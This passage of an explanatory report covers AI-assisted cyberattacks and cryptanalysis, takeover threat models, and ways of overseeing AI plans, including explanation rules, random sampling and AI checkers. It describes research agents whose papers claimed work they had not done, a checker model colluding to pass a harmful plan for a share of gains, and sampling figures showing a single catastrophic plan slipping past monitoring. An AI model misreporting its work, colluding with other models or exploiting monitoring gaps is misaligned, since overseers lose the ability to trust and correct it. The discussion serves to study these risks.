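New kinds of attack may follow. The NCSC's annual report, published in early November, forecast that AI would be used mainly to expand known techniques. But Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that, a week earlier, companies and governments had rushed to repair two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites rely on.

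Attackers also have less reason than defenders to understand what their tools do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders can't use AI as freely. An attacker may not care whether an AI agent breaks something, whereas a hospital must first make sure that an automatic defence won't shut down its own equipment. Skipping that step can also cause harm. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that rushed security updates caused November's outages at Microsoft, at banks and in American air traffic control.

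Events in cryptography went better. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Anthropic had published its July attacks openly because they affected no system in use. The HAWK attack had taken the model only about 60 hours. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found more serious weaknesses, in cryptography that protects the internet.

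The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and kept their methods secret. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat".

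Most organisations that now replace their cryptography won't know what is wrong with the old kind. They can reasonably accept the plan on trust, because cryptographers have examined the new standards in public for years and can judge them without knowing the weaknesses in the old ones. It also helped that the new standards were ready, since in 2010 there would have been no agreed standard to move to. In July, Green had said in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its systems.

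The companies argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes this argument more plausible, but both profit from continuing the research. Because they haven't said exactly when they found the weaknesses, outsiders can't tell how long internet users went without a warning.

### Whether a narrow advantage could be decisive

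If machines gained a decisive advantage over people, a catastrophe might require only that people accept one of their plans. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that machines could gain such an advantage by being much better in only one or two ways. They add that even small advantages can compound very quickly. A machine could think faster than people and wouldn't need sleep, and its copies could share what each had learned.

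A small advantage adds up over many contests. If one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of independent contests, it has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. A faster side may also be able to force more contests. But these figures depend on the losing side never changing the rules. People could disconnect a machine that kept beating them, if they noticed in time and the machine still depended on equipment they controlled.

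In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. However, they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much sooner, but clinical trials will still take years.

This weakens the claim that delay is harmful. If a drug has to spend six years in trials anyway, scientists can spend much of that time studying how it works without adding to the delay. But Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether testing could be made faster, so that the benefits arrive sooner. Faster testing would also leave less time to understand the drug.

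They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, machines will produce brilliant proofs for some time before brilliant strategies. Their main evidence is the study in which both agents' papers failed, and all three helped to write it. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are also getting better at less well-defined research, though the company still finds the agents' judgement weak.

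Which side is right may depend on the plan. Building a new kind of power station requires engineers, regulators and construction workers, any of whom can object, whereas a cyberattack requires almost nobody's cooperation. Even so, a shortage of human time delayed some of the autumn's attackers. After hackers had done their damage to one American company, it tried to pay a ransom, and they replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait, according to TechRadar.

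Organisations may also gradually remove their own bottlenecks. Christiano notes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who put an AI system to work often have to understand it quite well, but are likely to automate this step too. Large numbers of fast, expert systems could then make the world hard for people to follow, even if nobody faced one major decision about a plan.

### Ways to narrow the gap, and their costs

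An organisation could refuse to act on any plan until a member of its staff can explain it and answer questions about it. This would catch some errors, but it would also rule out good plans that nobody can explain yet. Such a rule would have kept doctors from using aspirin for seventy years. Training a model to write readable solutions can make it solve fewer problems, and its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Requiring explanations only for plans that people couldn't reverse would rule out fewer good plans.

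Staff could also study a random sample of plans. If they examined one in ten and always recognised a harmful one, a machine that produced 20 harmful plans would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting them all through. But a single catastrophic plan would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through. Sampling would therefore help to limit small, frequent harms but do little to prevent a disaster that takes only one plan.

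Slowing decisions down gives people more time to understand them, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against protecting the status quo for its own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. An organisation that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, worries that strong competition could force countries and companies to choose between deploying superintelligence and losing. Rivals would then have to agree to slow down together, and each would need a way to check whether the others were complying.

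Preparation can often reduce the harm that delay causes. An organisation that has fixed its basic security weaknesses can more safely take time to examine a proposed defence before switching it on. The NCSC also recommends planting decoys, such as false credentials, where no legitimate user would look. These decoys give early warning of an attack and use up the attacking agent's time. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected part of managing AI's risks, though it has to be built before anyone knows which attack will come.

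Using AI to check and explain other AI takes the least human time. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human graders later found, and never recommended accepting a paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and about 114 of the 135 failed its check for scientific integrity, usually because they described work the AI hadn't done. Scientists always agreed with the judge about the direction of the research, but agreed about its quality only around two thirds of the time.

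An AI checker is more reliable when it has something to compare the work with. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how agents rewrote a program that matches fragments of DNA or RNA to places in a genome. The new version gave the same result as the old one for more than 99.8 per cent of 10,000 short fragments from yeast. Without the old program, the researchers would have had to judge the results themselves, because the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct.

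Yudkowsky expects this approach to fail with very capable machines, because a checker could agree to pass a harmful plan in return for a share of the gains. That is speculation about future systems. A more ordinary danger is that a checker misses the same faults as the planner, especially if both are copies of one model. Using models from several developers should help, though it costs more and the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. People can test a checker by giving it plans with deliberate faults and counting how many it finds, but this only measures how well it finds the kinds of fault they already know how to make.
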